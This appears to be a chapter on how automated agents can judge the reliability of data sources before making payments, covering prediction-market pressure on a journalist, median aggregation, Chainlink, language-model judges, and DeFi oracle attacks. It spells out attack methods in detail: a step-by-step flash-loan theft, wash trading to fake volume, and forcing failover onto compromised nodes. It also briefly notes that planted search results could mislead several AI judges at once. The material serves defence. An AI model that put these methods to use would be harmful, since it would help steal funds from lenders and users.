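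People who keep records can also be pressured to change them. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh and hurt nobody. Polymarket users had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile didn't count under the rules. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (2026), Fabian describes the pressure to change the report. Strangers asked for a correction saying that only fragments had fallen. Someone circulated a forged email that showed Fabian agreeing, and a bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian. Someone who claimed to have $900,000 at risk then sent death threats. Fabian left the report as it was and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

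A record that nobody had much reason to falsify on the day it was published can become a target a week later if its keeper can still edit it. The Washington Post story *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that about $200,000 was at stake when 10 March ended. Bettors added another $7 million over the following days, after the journalist's report had appeared, while holders of a voting token argued over the outcome.

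Fabian told the Post that he had considered giving in "because it doesn't really matter". It mattered to almost no readers, because the blast was in an empty forest. Sources check and defend the facts that their own audience cares about, but a bet may depend on a fact that their audience doesn't care about.

### Defences

The best check is a second measurement that the same interference would not affect. A second thermometer in the same box at the Paris airport would have warmed up too, but one several kilometres away would not have. Ruben Hallali, whose firm certifies insurance that pays out automatically under set weather conditions, told Insurance Journal that his firm spotted the spike quickly because it had clients at the airport and was already watching the station. To check a news story, the agent needs to reach the person or office it is about, or a reporter who saw the event.

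An interest-rate benchmark is most naturally compared with loans that banks actually made. The German regulator BaFin defended EONIA, a rate for overnight loans in euros, on the grounds that the European Central Bank calculated it from real transactions. A bank can still distort such a rate, but it has to trade at a bad price to do so, which costs more than submitting a false number.

A rough comparison will miss small lies. In 2008, *Wall Street Journal* reporters compared LIBOR with the cost of insuring against the banks' default and concluded that LIBOR was too low. Eisl and colleagues explain that later researchers found suspicious patterns but no clear proof, partly because the cost of that insurance also changes for other reasons. A check like this could catch a five-degree jump in temperature but not an interest rate misreported by one point.

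Waiting takes less work, and it works well against false headlines. A delay of ten minutes would have protected an agent from the Associated Press hoax, and about half an hour would have protected it from the tariff story. The Institute for the Study of War now labels its map while edits are under way and again when the day's version is final, so an agent can ignore the unfinished one. But a delay also gives people time to pressure the record's keeper, as they did with Fabian. An agent should save a copy of the record when it first appears. If a later edit would reverse a payment, the agent should treat it as a new claim and look for separate evidence, such as a statement from the army or new footage.

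Rules of conduct can make a source harder to corrupt. In 2013, after the LIBOR scandal, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. Under these principles, the organisation that runs a benchmark should rely on real transactions where it can, publish its method, control conflicts of interest and keep records that an auditor can follow. Banks and others that submit figures should follow a code of conduct. An agent can check whether a provider says it follows the principles and whether an outside auditor agrees.

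Such rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. Economists at the University of Amsterdam (2017) found that LIBOR and its euro counterpart would remain open to collusion even after the reforms then planned. Regulators have since phased LIBOR out. Its main replacement for US dollars, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans secured by government debt.

Newspapers and research groups have accepted no such duties towards bettors. Responsible Statecraft reports that the institute told 404 Media it "strenuously objects" to people settling bets with its maps. A provider that has agreed to the job is a better choice. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes a deal under which Kalshi, a US prediction market, will settle some of its weather bets with data from The Weather Company. The company knows that money depends on its readings and can guard them accordingly. But it will also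 show Kalshi's odds in its own app, so it may have an interest in keeping the betting popular.

Finally, an agent comparing the cost of corrupting a source with the money that depends on it has to count everyone's money, not just its own. A $500 insurance claim that depends on the Paris airport's temperature is too small to attract an attacker, but a bettor who heats the sensor to win a different contract will trigger the claim anyway. Before relying on a source, the agent can search public prediction markets for bets that name it and add up the money at stake. The total will usually overstate what one cheat could win, since the best-known winner in Paris took about $21,000 out of markets worth $1.4 million. Even so, $21,000 is a strong incentive to tamper with an unguarded thermometer, so an agent with a large payment to make should find another source or hold the payment until it has a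 second reading.

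## Combining several sources

An agent that has several readings of the same fact needs a rule for combining them into one answer. The rule determines how many false readings the agent can tolerate, but no rule helps much if a single fault or intruder can falsify most of the readings at once.

### Means, trimmed means and medians

The mean gives the least protection against a dishonest source, because a single false report can move it by any amount. The trimmed mean, which LIBOR used, limits that effect by dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging. The median is the middle report when all the reports are sorted by value.

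If an agent has $2f+1$ reports and at most $f$ of them are false, the median always lies between the lowest and the highest honest report. For the median to be higher than every honest report, the median itself and the $f$ reports above it would all have to be false, which would take $f+1$ false reports. The same argument shows that the median can't be lower than every honest report. A trimmed mean that discards $f$ reports at each end also stays within this range.

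Take seven feeds for the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. When all seven are honest, they report $2,990, $2,995, $2,998, $3,000, $3,003, $3,006 and $3,008. An attacker who wants a high price should capture the lowest feeds first, because that removes low reports as well as adding high ones. In this table, every captured feed reports $6,000:

| Captured feeds | Mean | Trimmed mean (drops two at each end) | Median |
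|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 | $3,430 | $3,003 | $3,003 |
| 2 | $3,859 | $3,006 | $3,006 |
| 3 | $4,288 | $4,005 | $3,008 |
| 4 | $4,717 | $5,003 | $6,000 |

The median stays within the range reported by the honest feeds until the attacker controls four of the seven feeds, at which point the attacker can set it to any value. This trimmed mean can be pushed outside that range with only three, because it drops just two reports at each end. Even when the result stays within the range, the true price may lie outside it if the honest feeds share an error.

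### Sources that don't answer

An agent with seven feeds can tolerate three false reports only if all seven feeds respond. Over the internet, the agent can't tell whether a feed that hasn't responded is slow, has crashed, or has an operator who is deliberately withholding data. If the agent always waits for all seven, a single attacker can stall it forever.

So an agent with $n$ feeds, of which up to $f$ may be faulty, has to be ready to act on $n-f$ reports. The missing feeds might all be honest but slow, in which case $f$ of the reports it does have could be false. The honest reports outnumber the false ones only if

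$$n - 2f > f, \quad \text{or} \quad n \geq 3f+1$$

With seven feeds, $f$ is therefore two, not three. The agent can go ahead once five feeds have answered, because at least three of those five are honest. If an attacker controlled three feeds and one honest feed was late, half of the six reports would be false.

Machines that have to agree on a result face the same limit for a slightly different reason. A dishonest machine can send one answer to half the group and another to the rest, which engineers call a Byzantine fault. To avoid accepting two conflicting results, the group can require $n-f$ members to sign each one. Any two sets of signers then have at least $n-2f$ members in common. If that number is greater than $f$, at least one of the shared members is honest and won't sign both results. This again requires $n \geq 3f+1$.

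### One round of a Chainlink price feed

Chainlink runs the most widely used oracle networks. Its feed for the price of ether on the Ethereum blockchain has 31 nodes, which Chainlink selects, so the design allows for ten faulty ones. Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2021), in *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol*, describe how the nodes produce a price:

1. One node acts as leader and asks all 31 nodes for a price.
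2. Each node queries its own data source, signs the price and sends it to the leader.
3. Once the leader has 21 signed prices ($2f+1$), it waits through a short grace period for latecomers. It then sorts the prices and sends the list to every node.
4. Each node checks the signatures on the list. It signs the list only if the price has moved enough since the last update, or enough time has passed. For ether, the thresholds are normally 0.5% and one hour.
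5. When the leader has 11 signatures ($f+1$), at least one must come from an honest node. The leader sends out the signed report, and the nodes also forward it to one another.
6. The nodes try to submit the report to the blockchain in a random, staggered order. A contract there checks the signatures, stores the median as the official price and pays the nodes.

If a leader stalls, the other nodes time out and replace it. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that also handles data other than prices and makes the nodes agree on the order of results. It still tolerates faults in fewer than one third of the nodes.

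Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Is Not Enough*, examined 84,097 rounds of the ether feed. In one round, two nodes reported a price of about $27 billion while the others reported between $3,862 and $3,892. A mean would have put ether at about $1.7 billion. The median barely changed, which is a strong argument for using it.

The guarantee is weaker when the market moves fast, because honest nodes then report different prices. In one volatile round, the reports ran from $3,077 to $3,510, a spread of 13% of the price, and the guarantee allows any result within that spread. Zhai and colleagues simulated ten colluding nodes. With an honest leader, the colluders could shift the price by up to 3.57% on average, depending on the round. A corrupt leader can do more, because it can wait for all the reports, keep the 21 highest and pretend the others never arrived. That raised the largest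 average shift to 8.47%.

In nine rounds out of ten, though, the average shift was at most about 0.2% with an honest leader and 0.5% with a corrupt one. Zhai and colleagues don't show that any nodes have colluded. But an attacker can wait for a volatile round, when lending contracts sell the most collateral. The lending service Aave had 13 such sales during the round with the 13% spread. A falsely low price could have given the buyers up to 175 ether too much, worth about $565,000.

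Zhai and colleagues recommend planning for a smaller share of faulty nodes and changing the rule for combining prices. With 31 nodes and at most six faulty, the contract would discard the six highest and six lowest prices, then average every sixth price from the remainder. Colluders who submit false prices could then move the result only within a range at most a third as wide as the spread of honest prices. In a test with 25 prices, blockchain fees were about 5% higher than with the median. An agent that merges its own feeds could more simply postpone large payments while prices from honest feeds are far apart.

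### Failures with a shared cause

All of these thresholds depend only on the number of faulty sources, regardless of the cause. If one software bug can affect all 31 nodes, planning for ten faulty nodes gives no protection against it. In both versions of the protocol, Breidenbach and colleagues call it a weakness that their model leaves out errors that take down the whole network at once.

Engineers of safety-critical software met the problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method assumes that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide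 whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests, eight programs failed together. If failures were independent, this would happen in only about one in 5,000 experiments of this size, even if every program failed 1% of the tests.

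The likely explanation is that some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. When the researchers asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Data services can also share difficulties. A stock split or a redesigned government website could cause errors in several of them on the same morning, even if they share no code. Running several versions can still be safer than running one, but by less than if their errors were independent.

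Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program. An agent's designer might also ask several language models to judge the same claim.

### Three models and 1,189 questions

Tarun Kota's thesis *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (May 2026) tested three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, on 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. For each question, the models had to work out from search results whether an event had happened. Individually, they were right between 81.2% and 82.4% of the time.

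If three judges are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.82$ this comes to 91.4%. The actual majority was right 82.9% of the time. Giving more weight to models that stated higher confidence raised its accuracy to 83.43%, about one percentage point better than the best single model.

The models often got the same questions wrong. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.529 to 0.689, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, Meta's model was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% across all questions.

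Some of these shared errors came from the evidence, because Kota gave all three models the same packet of up to ten search results. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. Powell did, but none of the ten results mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Other errors came from similar reasoning. The models had figures showing that a budget bill would probably cut more than $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, but all three answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

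The models never searched separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the correlation would disappear if they did. It was designed to compare their reasoning, and a shared packet suits that purpose. It is a poor arrangement for an agent, though, because three models reading the same search results amount to only one source.

Kota also tried letting the models debate. Each model answered, read the other two models' reasoning and answered again. The majority of the final answers was right only about 76% of the time. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models talking the others out of correct answers, but the counts in the thesis don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so the debate had little net effect. The final scores imply that each model was already right about 75% or 76% of the time before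 it saw the others' reasoning. Kota describes that first round as identical to the independent test, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

When the three models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. When all three agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, and when their average stated confidence was also about 0.91 or higher, accuracy rose to 97.87%. This last group made up 47% of the questions. Kota proposes settling those automatically and sending the rest to people.

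Engineers have long used disagreement as a stop signal. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. In a Swedish railway system with two programs, a mismatch turned the signals red.

Kota chose the confidence threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so the 97.87% figure may not hold for other questions. Newer models will also score differently. About 12 of the 563 answers in the group were still wrong, which may be too many for an agent that makes large payments. Nobody was trying to deceive the models in this test. An attacker who could plant false pages in the shared search results might produce three confident answers that agree and are all wrong.

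### The KelpDAO theft

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH and had a bridge that moved it between blockchains. When someone locked tokens on one blockchain, the bridge released the same amount on another, so it needed an oracle to confirm that the tokens had been locked. On 18 April 2026, thieves used a false confirmation to take 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

The bridge relied on a single verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the messaging system the bridge used. The verifier got its data about the other blockchain from several nodes, some run by LayerZero and others by outside companies.

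LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), published on 18 May after an investigation with two security firms, traces the theft to early March. The attackers, whom the investigators link to North Korea, tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malware. They used the developer's stolen login sessions to reach two of LayerZero's data nodes and alter their software. The altered nodes returned false data only to the verifier. LayerZero's monitoring tools queried the same nodes and received correct data, so they raised no alarm.

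The outside nodes still had the true record, so the attackers flooded them with traffic until they stopped responding. The verifier then automatically switched to the only nodes still working, the two altered ones. About an hour later, it signed a confirmation for a deposit that had never happened, so the attackers didn't need to steal its signing keys.

This automatic switch is called failover. It works well against accidents, because a power cut at one company doesn't make another company's data less reliable. But an attacker who causes an outage also chooses which sources are left. Chainlink's protocol is more cautious. If too many nodes are faulty or unresponsive, it may stop producing prices rather than accept a smaller quorum.

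An agent should require the same number of sources to agree, even during an outage. The drawback is that an attacker can then halt the agent by flooding its sources. A delay usually costs less than a false payment, but a lender that can't sell collateral while prices are collapsing may lose a lot of money by waiting.

The data nodes also looked more independent than they were. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, called the two altered nodes "independent nodes running on separate clusters". The later report adds that they were in different regions. This separation didn't protect them, because the attacker reached both nodes through one developer's credentials.

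### Who was responsible

LayerZero at first blamed Kelp for using a single verifier against its advice, and insisted the protocol had worked exactly as intended. Kelp replied that the single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, that LayerZero staff had approved it, and that the break-in had happened on LayerZero's own systems. Kelp pointed to data showing that about 47% of some 2,665 active applications had the same setup, yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. Kelp also said LayerZero's verifier had signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, before Kelp paused its contracts and blocked them.

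LayerZero countered that Kelp had started with several verifiers and then manually cut them to one. According to Unchained, a researcher known as Banteg couldn't prove which setup Kelp had originally used, but observed that LayerZero's default was the setup LayerZero had criticised in its statement.

The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that on 8 May LayerZero apologised for its communication and conceded that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transfers. The full report, released ten days later, repeats the claim that Kelp had gone from two verifiers to one. Kelp still says that LayerZero approved the configuration, according to the news site The Defiant.

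Both claims could be true, since Kelp could have removed a verifier with LayerZero's approval. The report lists two layers that failed: the single verifier, which was the application's responsibility, and the defences around the data nodes, which were LayerZero's. Either company could probably have prevented the theft. A second verifier that didn't depend on the same data nodes would have refused to sign. Requiring data from LayerZero's own nodes and the outside nodes to match would have blocked the forgery even with one verifier.

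LayerZero now refuses to sign as the only verifier. It also requires agreement among several data sources that differ in provider, hosting environment and location. It is writing a second version of its verifier software so that one bug is less likely to affect both.

### Testing for independence

Before counting two feeds as two sources, an agent's designer should look for anything that could make both fail together:

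| What the feeds might share | What to find out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream data | Which exchange, agency or reporter each feed's data originally comes from | Several feeds repeat one clerk's mistake |
| Software | Which programs, language models and search engines each feed uses | One bug or misleading page affects every answer |
| Operator | Who can log in to each system and who holds its signing keys | One stolen login exposes several feeds |
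| Owner | Which company or investors control each provider | One manager can order several feeds to change a figure |
| Hosting | Which cloud company, account and region each feed runs in | One outage or break-in reaches them all |

Some providers won't answer these questions, so it helps to study how their feeds have failed. Agreement on a correct price is little evidence of a shared dependency, because independent feeds should agree on it too. Two feeds that stop reporting in the same minute, or publish the same wrong number, probably do share one. Statistical methods can search for such patterns in a long record of reports, but a clean record doesn't rule out a shared weakness that nobody has attacked yet.

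The agent should also compare the answers it receives itself, because a dashboard that queries the same feed from another address may get different answers, as LayerZero's monitoring tools did. OpenZeppelin, a security company, passes on advice from the emergency response group SEAL 911 to compare answers across independent gateways and treat any mismatch as a possible attack. The designer can also rehearse an outage by blocking access to some of the feeds and checking that the agent stops instead of accepting the remaining answers.

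The last step is to count how many separate systems an attacker would have to break into. Suppose three of the seven ether feeds resell prices from one exchange, two more run in the same cloud account, and the other two share nothing. An attacker needs four feeds to control the median, but can capture five with two break-ins, one at the exchange and one at the cloud account. If one of the other four feeds is late, the exchange alone supplies half of the reports. Adding an eighth feed that resells the same exchange's prices would make the agent less safe, because the exchange would then supply half of the reports even when every feed is on time.

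## Reading prices from markets

An attacker can make an exchange report a misleading price without breaking into it, because a large enough buy order will push the price up. People really traded at the reported price, but it may be a very poor guide to what the asset will fetch an hour later.

### The cost of moving a price

The cost is easiest to calculate for an automated pool, which many blockchain exchanges use instead of matching buyers with sellers. The pool is a contract that holds $x$ tokens and $y$ dollars. Under the most common rule, called constant product, every trade must leave $xy$ unchanged apart from fees, and the price of a token is $y/x$. A buyer adds dollars and removes tokens, so the price rises.

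If the dollars in the pool grow by some factor, the tokens must shrink by the same factor, and the price grows by its square. To multiply the price by $m$, an attacker therefore has to multiply the dollars by $\sqrt{m}$, which takes

$$y(\sqrt{m} - 1)$$

In return the attacker gets $x(1 - 1/\sqrt{m})$ tokens, worth $y(1 - 1/\sqrt{m})$ at the original price. Other traders soon notice the high price and sell tokens into the pool until it returns to normal. The attacker is left holding tokens that cost more than they are worth, and has lost

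$$y(\sqrt{m} - 1) - y\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right) = y\left(\sqrt{m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} - 2\right)$$

For a pool with $1 million on each side, this gives:

| Price multiplied by | Money committed | Loss once others trade the price back |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $49,000 | $2,300 |
| 2 | $414,000 | $121,000 |
| 10 | $2.16 million | $1.48 million |
| 100 | $9 million | $8.1 million |

A 10% price move costs the attacker about $2,300 and can be enough to trigger the sale of a borrower's collateral. The cost is proportional to the size of the pool, so a hundredfold rise in a pool with $10,000 on each side would cost only $81,000.

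An agent can read a pool's balances and do this calculation before relying on the pool's price. The result will be too high for pools that let depositors restrict their money to a range of prices, because outside that range there may be almost nothing to trade against.

Large markets are much harder to move. Amini and Feinstein (2026) observe in *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* that the known weaknesses of crypto price oracles mostly affect rarely traded tokens. Distorting the price of a big US stock could be prohibitively expensive and might also get the attacker into legal trouble.

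### Flash loans

A flash loan removes the need for capital. The lender provides tokens without collateral, on condition that the borrower repays them, with a fee, within the same transaction. A blockchain transaction either completes or has no effect, so if the borrower doesn't repay, nothing the borrower did with the tokens takes effect.

Suppose a lending contract reads its price directly from the pool with $1 million on each side, and lends up to 70% of the value of any deposit. In a single transaction, an attacker can:

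1. Take out a flash loan of about $1.41 million.
2. Buy $1 million of the token on a larger market at the normal price.
3. Spend the other $414,000 in the small pool, which doubles the price there.
4. Deposit the tokens from step 2 with the lending contract, which values them at $2 million and lends $1.4 million.
5. Sell the tokens from step 3 back into the small pool.
6. Repay the flash loan, abandon the deposit and keep nearly $400,000.

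Step 5 makes the manipulation cheap. Nobody else can trade in the middle of the transaction, so the attacker sells back into the pool at the same inflated prices. The attacker pays two trading fees, which total about $2,500 if the pool charges 0.3% per trade, instead of losing $121,000.

An agent that reads the pool from an ordinary server, between blocks, never sees the false price created by a flash loan, because that price is gone by the time the transaction ends. The danger is to contracts that a stranger can call halfway through a transaction. These contracts can protect themselves by using a price from an earlier block, which a flash loan can't change. To distort that price, an attacker has to leave it distorted when the block ends, and other traders can then profit by correcting it.

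### Averaging over time

A time-weighted average price raises the cost further, because the attacker has to distort the price for longer or by more. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a half-hour average covers 150 blocks. If $p_i$ is the price at the end of block $i$, the arithmetic and geometric averages over $n$ blocks are

$$A = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}, \qquad G = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

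They respond very differently to a false price that lasts for one block out of 150:

| False price in one block | Change in arithmetic average | Change in geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the true price | +66% | +3.1% |
| One hundredth of the true price | −0.7% | −3.0% |

To double the arithmetic average in one block, the attacker has to multiply the price by 151, which costs about $10.4 million in the $1 million pool. To double the geometric average in one block, the attacker would have to multiply the price by a 46-digit number. The cheapest way to double the geometric average is to double the price in all 150 blocks. If other traders push the price back down after every block, the attacker loses $121,000 each time, or about $18 million in total.

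The geometric average therefore works well for valuing collateral, where the main danger is a price that is too high. For a borrowed token, the danger is a price that is too low, because it understates borrowers' debts. The arithmetic average gives better protection against a brief fall in that price.

All of this assumes that other traders correct the price promptly. If nobody is watching the token, the attacker can double the price once, leave it there for half an hour and lose at most $121,000. A validator, one of the computers that take turns adding blocks, can also exploit two turns in a row by raising the price at the end of the first block and lowering it at the start of the second, before anyone else can trade. This requires the validator's own money, since a flash loan can't last from one block to the next.

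*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* reports that a set of defences including time-weighted averaging reduced price distortion in simulated attacks from 55.56% to under 5%. That is encouraging, but real attackers can see which average a contract uses and plan around it.

### Attackers who use their own money

Flash loans got much of the early attention, and some early estimates of the losses were too high. In 2023, *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, put thefts "directly attributable to flash loans" at over $6.5 billion. A later study by Tim Hall and Remo Stieger in the *Journal of Financial Crime* found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. Their total for all attacks on decentralised finance was $6.568 billion,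 so the blog post had probably counted every kind of attack.

Hall and Stieger also found that attacks on flaws in a contract's logic, as opposed to its price data, rose from 28% of flash-loan losses before February 2022 to 55% afterwards, according to *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026). A few large thefts could account for much of this rise. The two biggest, $197 million from the lender Euler and $181 million from the service Beanstalk, both fall in the later period and make up nearly a third of all losses in the study. But CryptoSlate's *DeFi's old hack vectors are fading* also attributes 89.1% of losses in 2025 to logic bugs.

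*Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026), by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counts 32 such attacks in 2026 by the end of August, already more than in any earlier year. They made up about one in eight hacks, compared with one in 17 in 2022, although their share of the money stolen stayed flat. The count includes attacks without flash loans, which Hall and Stieger's study excludes by design.

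The best-known of these is the October 2022 attack on Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on the Solana blockchain. Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts and used one to sell the other many contracts that tracked the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied Mango's price data, and its price rose more than tenfold within an hour. The account that bought the contracts now showed a large paper profit, and Mango let him borrow about $110 million of other tokens against it.

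Eisenberg later returned about $67 million and insisted that the trades were legal. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but a judge threw out the verdicts in 2025, partly because prosecutors hadn't shown that he made a false statement to Mango. The oracle had reported the exchanges' prices correctly throughout.

On 30 August 2026, something very similar happened to Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. An attacker raised the price of its token, TONIC, about a hundredfold in 20 minutes and borrowed against the token. TRM Labs found that people had traded only about $305,000 of TONIC in the previous week. Wise (2026) reports in *Crypto.com-promoted Tectonic forces Cronos to halt, rewind* that Tectonic's documentation listed only two sources for the price, Crypto.com and an exchange called VVS Finance.

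Early estimates put the amount borrowed at about $75 million, but Cronos later raised the figure to $120.4 million, according to The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Cronos's validators halted the blockchain and erased the transactions. This reversed $111.2 million, but the attacker had already moved the remaining $9.19 million to other blockchains. Few victims can count on such a reversal, and an agent that had sold goods for tokens on Cronos that afternoon might have had its payment erased too.

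Tectonic would lend only 20% of the value of TONIC collateral, but 20% of a price that is 100 times too high is still 20 times what the token is worth. Averaging the price over half an hour would have reduced the error but not removed it. If the price had been 100 times its normal level for the last ten minutes of that window, the arithmetic average would have been 34 times the normal level and the geometric average 4.6 times.

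Comparing two feeds doesn't stop a patient attacker. Venus, a lender on BNB Chain, took its price for the token THE from one oracle and checked it against another. In March 2026 an attacker started buying THE heavily, and the two feeds moved so far apart that Venus rejected the price for about 37 minutes. The attacker kept buying on several exchanges until the feeds agreed on a price that was too high, and Venus accepted it, according to *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026). A separate flaw let the attacker get around the limit on deposits. The attacker borrowed about $14.9 million, and Venus was left with roughly $2 million in debts that nobody would repay.

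The investigators found no net gain in the attacker's visible accounts, because the price collapsed and other traders bought the collateral cheaply. They suspect the attacker might have made money from bets on THE elsewhere. Either way, Venus lost money, so a lender can't assume it is safe just because an attack looks unprofitable.

Lenders often can't tighten their terms once an attack has started, because many contracts impose a waiting period on changes to their settings (Zbandut and Goldstein, 2026, *Vault as a credit instrument*). Lenders therefore have to decide in advance which tokens have a market large enough to trust.

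### Fake liquidity and fake volume

An agent can use a liquidity filter, which ignores any market with too little money in it. It can also use volume weighting, which gives more influence to prices at which people traded more. Both help against accidents and lazy attackers, but an attacker can fake liquidity and volume.

Nostra, a lender on the Starknet blockchain, lost about $3.5 million in September 2026 to an attacker who had built a trading pool. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) draws on several security researchers to reconstruct the attack. The attacker opened a new pool for Nostra's token, NSTR, and put in about 1.5 SolvBTC, a token backed by bitcoin, at prices far from NSTR's usual price. This seems to have been enough for GeckoTerminal, a price-tracking site, to start using the pool as a reference. One small purchase moved the quote from a fraction of a cent to just over $99, because almost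 nothing was for sale at the prices in between.

Nostra's oracle, Pragma, blended this quote with a sound one that was less than 11 minutes older. A median would not have helped, because the median of two numbers is their mean. The blended price was about 8,300 times NSTR's real price. The attacker then borrowed more than six times the estimated value of all the NSTR in circulation, without using a flash loan. Pragma says it had warned Nostra that the feed was high-risk.

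A better filter would have measured how much money it takes to move the price by, say, 2% in either direction, and required the pool to have had that depth for several weeks. Even then, an attacker can deposit money in a pool, wait, and take most of it back after the attack, so it helps to check whether the money comes from many depositors or one.

A volume-weighted average multiplies each price $p_i$ by the number of tokens $v_i$ that changed hands at that price:

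$$\text{average} = \frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_i v_i}$$

If people trade 9,900 tokens at $10 on one exchange and 100 tokens at $20 on another, the volume-weighted average price is $10.10, whereas a plain average of the two prices is $15. But an attacker can trade the same 100 tokens back and forth between two accounts until the second exchange has also recorded a volume of 9,900, which raises the weighted average to $15. At 0.3% per trade, the fees would be about $600, and an attacker who had supplied the second exchange's liquidity pool would get most of that back.

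In April 2026, thieves used this kind of fake trading to steal about $285 million from a service called Drift Protocol. They invented a currency called CarbonVote Token, put a few thousand dollars into a pool for it and traded it among themselves to create a history of prices near $1. TRM Labs thinks the critical failure was that the thieves tricked people who controlled Drift's settings, but Drift's oracles also treated the token as a real asset. Averaging prices over a longer period would not have helped, because every price in the token's history was fake.

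### One exchange's order book

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had problems in October 2025 because it relied on its own prices. Many of its customers had pledged USDe, a token that Ethena issues and designed to stay worth about a dollar, as collateral. During a market crash on 10 October, USDe fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar on other large markets. Binance valued the collateral using its own order book, the list of offers to buy and sell, so it marked down the collateral and forcibly closed many of these customers' positions.

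Some traders alleged a deliberate attack, but panic selling could have caused the same result. When most buyers withdraw their offers, a few desperate sellers can set the price. Binance paid about $283 million to compensate customers hit by the fall in USDe and two other tokens. It also began taking into account what a holder could get by redeeming each token with its issuer when valuing the tokens.

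The lending service Aave avoided most of this trouble because it priced USDe the same as USDT, a much larger token that also tracks the dollar. But if USDe had really collapsed, Aave would have kept lending against it at USDT's price.

The 65-cent price was also correct for anyone who had to sell USDe on Binance at that moment, since they would have received about that much. An agent should therefore decide whether it needs to know what it could sell an asset for now or what the asset is likely to be worth after the panic. To estimate the likely later value, it should check the prices on several exchanges and the redemption price.

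### Stale prices

An average that filters out a brief attack is also slow to reflect a real crash. Suppose a token falls from $1,000 to $600 and stays there. Five minutes later, its half-hour arithmetic average is still $933. A contract that lends 70% of the average price would lend $653 against a token worth $600, so a borrower could take the loan, abandon the token and gain $53 without manipulating the price.

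A five-minute average would have caught up by then, but it is easier to attack. Doubling it with a one-block spike in the $1 million pool would cost $3.3 million instead of $10.4 million. A lender can reduce both risks by valuing collateral at the lower of the current price and the average. But a brief dip, whether real or engineered, can then trigger the sale of an honest borrower's deposit.

Feeds that publish only occasional updates have a similar problem. With its usual thresholds, Chainlink's ether feed updates when the price moves 0.5% or an hour passes. A price that is 50 minutes old may therefore still be good, because the market has barely moved. But the nodes may also have stopped working, and the agent can't tell which until the hourly update fails to arrive. An error of 0.5% hardly matters to a lender that keeps a 30% margin, but an exchange that charges 0.1% per trade would lose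 money to anyone who noticed that its price was out of date.

*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* calls this a push feed, because the oracle decides when to post a price. With a pull feed, such as Pyth's, the user fetches a recent signed price and submits it when needed. This is faster, but it lets the user choose which price to submit. If a contract accepts any price from the last minute, a trader can wait a minute and submit the most profitable price from that period. The contract should accept only very recent prices.

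Pyth can update its prices every 300 to 400 milliseconds, but the prices users see can be older. In *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus*, Kamat (2026) compared Pyth's prices for bitcoin, ether and Solana's token SOL with those on the exchange OKX, using 164,002 observations made between May and July 2026. The median Pyth price was 2 seconds old, and 21.4% were at least 5 seconds old. Older prices tended to be further from the OKX price, with a correlation of about 0.28.

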